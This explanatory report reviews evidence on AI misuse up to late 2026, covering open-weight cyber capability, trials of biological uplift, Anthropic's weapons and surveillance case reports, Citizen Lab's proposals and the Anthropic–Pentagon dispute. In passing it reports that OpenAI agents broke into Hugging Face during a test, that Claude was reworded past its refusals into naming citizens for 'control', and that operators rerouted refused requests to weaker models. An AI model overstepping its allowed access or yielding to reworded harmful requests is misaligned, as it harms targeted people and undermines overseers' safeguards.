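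On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models and six to ten months for most of 2025. This suggests that the gap had narrowed, though AISI cautioned that it might not stay narrow.

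Limiting access therefore gives defenders a head start of perhaps half a year. This helps if they can find and fix flaws in that time, but many organisations are slow to install fixes, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used published Firefox security fixes to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

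Access to closed models is also hard to limit. The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so its costs and traffic appeared to belong to those customers. Monitoring can eventually expose such a user, as it did here, but only after some of the damage is done.

### Biological weapons: the early trials

Weidinger and colleagues wrote only about software for weapons, but most later research has looked at whether a model's knowledge of biology or chemistry could help someone make a weapon.

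The research institute RAND published one of the first controlled tests, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts scored how workable the plans were. Across the 15 teams compared, scores did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 64% of the time.

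OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger test of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both studies used models that are long out of date, and both tested plans only on paper.

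Later models have helped people far more with answering written questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an experiment with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But someone who can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may be unable to carry it out.

### Novices in a real laboratory

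Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested practical skill directly in a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks resembling those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

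| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with models got further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped modestly, but a very large effect on this kind of work is unlikely.

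The participants' experience suggests why the effect was not larger. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle equipment. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and novices can't easily recognise such errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and they became less confident during the trial that the models were helping.

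These results surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, against 12% of the other group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely.

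### What the trial leaves open

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. The organisers also simplified the problem by supplying the laboratory and materials and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project.

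The laboratory trial tested only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some training may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers, while specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Some evidence suggests that experts benefit, at least in planning. In an exercise described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. A comparable laboratory trial with experts would be much harder to run, because teams of specialists are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

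The models have changed too. An essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, describes the trial's result as a snapshot of mid-2025. Its author, who helped run the trial, counted four new leading models released during it. The essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and preparing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. This seems sensible for closed models, whose developers can tighten safeguards later, but would not work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

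### The weapons cases of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The researchers were working scientists, so the novice trial's results apply least to them. In one case, a service used by dozens of life scientists sent Claude requests for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, and the service's developers later redirected refused questions to models with weaker safeguards.

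A second researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models had provided mainly clerical help. In the third case, a customer used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or poisons. Anthropic's filter did little to stop this work because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe.

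It is unclear whether any of this was malicious use. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and did not allege that they intended harm. A study of how a virus evades the immune system can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists themselves may not know how their employer will use it. Weidinger and colleagues had the same problem with the satirist and the swindler, but a mistake here could do far more harm. Anthropic concluded that companies should offer their strongest biological capabilities only to users they have checked.

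The same Anthropic publication describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four were about designing weapons or their software, and the other two were about buying goods and gathering intelligence. In Yemen, a group used several copies of Claude in place of a team of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A Russian group worked on a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It had loaded some of the code onto real hardware, but Anthropic reported no use in combat.

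These cases match the 2021 prediction about weapons software much more closely than the biological cases do. The groups already had expertise and equipment, so the model probably helped mainly by speeding up their programming. Nobody has run a trial to measure the speedup.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, as METR described in an August investigation. No user had intended harm, so this was not malicious use as Weidinger and colleagues defined it.

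## Surveillance and censorship since 2022

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues predicted that an official could show a language model some examples of dissent and have it find more, replacing many human analysts. Public evidence of this began to appear in 2025. By September 2026 AI companies had described several government-linked operations, some of which had also used a model to build their surveillance systems.

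### The first public cases

In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably based in China, whose users were promoting a social media monitoring tool. The users said it sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in Western countries. They used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code and write sales material, but the tool itself seemed to run on other models, including Meta's open-weight Llama. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies had asked for help with proposals for monitoring systems. One proposed system, which may never have been built, would have compared travel bookings with police records to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

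Charles Rollet (2025), in *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, described 133,000 examples of content, found on an unsecured server, that someone was using to help a language model flag sensitive writing. The subjects included police corruption, rural poverty and Taiwan. The system closely matches the 2021 prediction, though the data did not reveal who had built it.

China also censors what models write. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot may refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Weidinger and colleagues had considered only models that sort text people write.

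### The model as analyst

In September 2026, Anthropic described in detail a Chinese operation that used Claude for "public opinion monitoring", the party-state's term for tracking and managing what people say online. The operation processed between 15 and more than 30 foreign news items a day. Claude scored each item for political sensitivity, rewrote it in official vocabulary (changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities", for example) and put it into a briefing for officials. Some briefings recommended action that only a state could take.

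The model mainly saved this operation the work of scoring, rewriting and formatting. One person could read 30 articles in a day, so the operation did not need a model to read them.

An Iranian operation handled far more text. Anthropic associated its two linked units with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude to analyse the connections between accounts in 155,216 tweets, and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The same unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Anthropic could see the work on the tweets, but the number of people profiled is the unit's own figure, and Claude may have played no part in many of the profiles.

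Sorting text on this scale can produce many mistakes. Suppose that one post in 1,000 expresses dissent, and that a model finds 95% of those posts but wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a million posts, it would find 950 of the 1,000 that express dissent and wrongly flag 49,950 others, so about 98% of the flagged posts would be errors. Officials would still have only about 51,000 posts to read instead of a million, so even a poor classifier saves them labour. Such a classifier is much more dangerous to ordinary people if officials act on the results without checking them.

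There is some evidence that models are replacing analysts. Anthropic reported that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit had shrunk from many teams to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI was making surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. But nobody has published an estimate of the cost of surveillance like Musser's for propaganda.

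At least one large programme still needed many people. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had edited status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports suggested the operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One tactic was to file abusive complaints about dissidents' social media accounts. This lets officials try to silence people on foreign platforms, where they cannot delete posts themselves.

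### The model as engineer

Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The platform covers all three national mobile networks, which together have about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a speaker who changes SIM card and flag people who use encryption. It can also produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number, using a language model that runs on local computers, and Claude did not analyse the data.

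The second Iranian unit also used Claude for software engineering. It built a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but collected users' identities from social networks. Both Iranian units fed data into a shared system called "Arman". Each person's file in it listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and included a tab marked "action".

| Operation | What Anthropic saw on its service | What rests on claims or inference |
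|---|---|---|
| China | 15 to 30 or more news items a day, scored and rewritten | That a contractor was working for government clients (medium confidence) |
| Iran | Analysis of 155,216 tweets, with 39 accounts named | That one unit had profiled 6,388 people in a year (the unit's claim) |
| Mali | Software design and code for a platform covering about 25 million SIM cards | That the user was a consultant to the intelligence service (judged likely) |

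Weidinger and colleagues treated harmful code and surveillance as separate risks. The Malian case combines them, and suggests that a model may help a government build a collection system that it lacks the programmers to build itself.

A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic also used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and translate their replies as they arrived. The operator wanted to recruit informants who could report on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. ECNL (2026), a European non-profit that works on civil society law, uses the term digital transnational repression for states' use of technology to monitor, intimidate or silence people across borders. Such work has often required staff who speak the targets' language, and a language model removes much of that need.

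### Bans and refusals

In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues recommended limiting access to models and monitoring their use. Anthropic banned the accounts in every surveillance case it described, but the effect of a ban depended on how far the work had progressed. In June 2026 it banned a commercial operator that was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the operator had used the system's later stages against real targets.

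The ban in Mali ended the consultant's access to Claude but came too late to stop the platform, which was already finished and runs on local computers with local models. A ban cannot remove software that an operator already has, though it can deprive the operator of future repairs and improvements.

An operator who uses a model only as an analyst loses more from a ban at first, because the daily work stops. But an open-weight model can take over, since sorting text is fairly easy. Klein told Axios that Anthropic had seen operators move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Restricting only the most powerful models would not have prevented these cases, since all of them involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos models.

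Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. A request for a browser extension that reads social media profiles may come from a marketing firm, a researcher or a security service, and the code can look much the same in each case.

Users could also get past a refusal by rewording the request. Claude at first refused a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control" and included measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

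A model's refusal may not stop an operation. ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later edited status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

### What Citizen Lab researchers propose

On 12 October 2026, three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to civil society, responded in the online journal Just Security to Anthropic's cases. As the anoni.net community recounts in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate threat category. Their proposals cover notifying targets, refusing requests and preserving evidence.

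Google and Apple already warn users they believe a state has attacked. Warning people is harder for an AI company, because those under surveillance may never have used its service. The researchers therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members understand. Their earlier interviews found that digital threats make people fearful and isolated, and lead some to censor themselves or give up activism. Weidinger and colleagues had predicted this chilling effect. A vague warning might make it worse, so a useful warning would need to explain what the operator was looking for and how people could protect themselves.

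The researchers argue that companies should decide what to refuse by looking for combinations of activity instead of obvious keywords. A user who monitors social media, works out where people are, infers their politics and looks for their vulnerabilities may be preparing to repress them, even if each request seems harmless. This approach would probably catch more misuse than judging each request alone, but it might also flag journalists and human rights investigators, who use some of the same methods.

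If a company bans an account without preserving its prompts and files, it may lose the best record of who ordered the surveillance and whom it targeted. A court or a victim may need that record long after the ban. But keeping it means storing sensitive information about the victims, so the company would need strict rules on who could see it.

The anoni.net community found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI by 8 November.

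### What makes surveillance "illegitimate"?

Weidinger and colleagues called this risk "illegitimate surveillance and censorship" but did not say who decides what is illegitimate. This omission hardly matters for fraud, which almost every country forbids, but it matters for surveillance because the user may be a government acting under its own laws.

One possible test is whether the surveillance is legal where it takes place. According to Anthropic, the Malian platform fails this test because Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that produces dossiers. The test's weakness is that a government can change the law. If Mali dropped the court-order requirement, the same platform could pass. Chinese police who monitor people with grievances may already be acting within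 Chinese law.

A human rights test avoids this problem by asking whether surveillance is lawful, necessary for a legitimate purpose and proportionate to it. A platform that collects data on every phone user in a country would be very hard to justify as necessary or proportionate, with or without a warrant rule. The Citizen Lab researchers relied on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should address human rights harms they are involved in. But the principles are not a binding treaty, and governments disagree about what surveillance is necessary. China has signed the main treaty on civil and political rights but never ratified it.

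A company can apply its own usage policy much faster than a court can rule. Anthropic's policy forbids non-consensual surveillance and profiling, and the use of its services to violate civil liberties. Read literally, the policy would forbid even a wiretap approved by a judge, because the target does not consent. A policy can protect people whose laws do not protect them, but the company writes it, interprets it and can change it without a public vote.

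### The dispute with the US Defense Department

In January 2026 the US Defense Department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department proposed legality as the test, but Anthropic wanted its own policy to apply as well.

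The difference matters when surveillance is legal. For instance, US agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could combine such records into detailed profiles of very large numbers of people. A contract that allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes would permit this wherever it is legal.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

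Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, defended the government's position in a statement quoted by the radio station WFMD, writing that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces unsure whether an essential tool will work when they need it. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, the government also feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed restrictions into its products.

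Anthropic argues that the designation was retaliation for its public statements about AI safety, and that the department gave it no chance to respond beforehand. It also points out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. This is hard to explain if the department feared sabotage, though it may have needed time to replace the model.

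The department's need for a dependable tool is a good reason to choose another supplier. It is also some reason to care about subcontractors, since a restricted model inside another company's product could cause the same problem. It is a much weaker reason to label a company that has openly stated its restrictions a security risk.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department had made two designations under different laws, so there are two cases. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was aimed at suppliers that might secretly manipulate a product,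 not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September. Even if Anthropic wins, the department can buy from a supplier that accepts all lawful uses, which would leave US law as the main limit on domestic surveillance.
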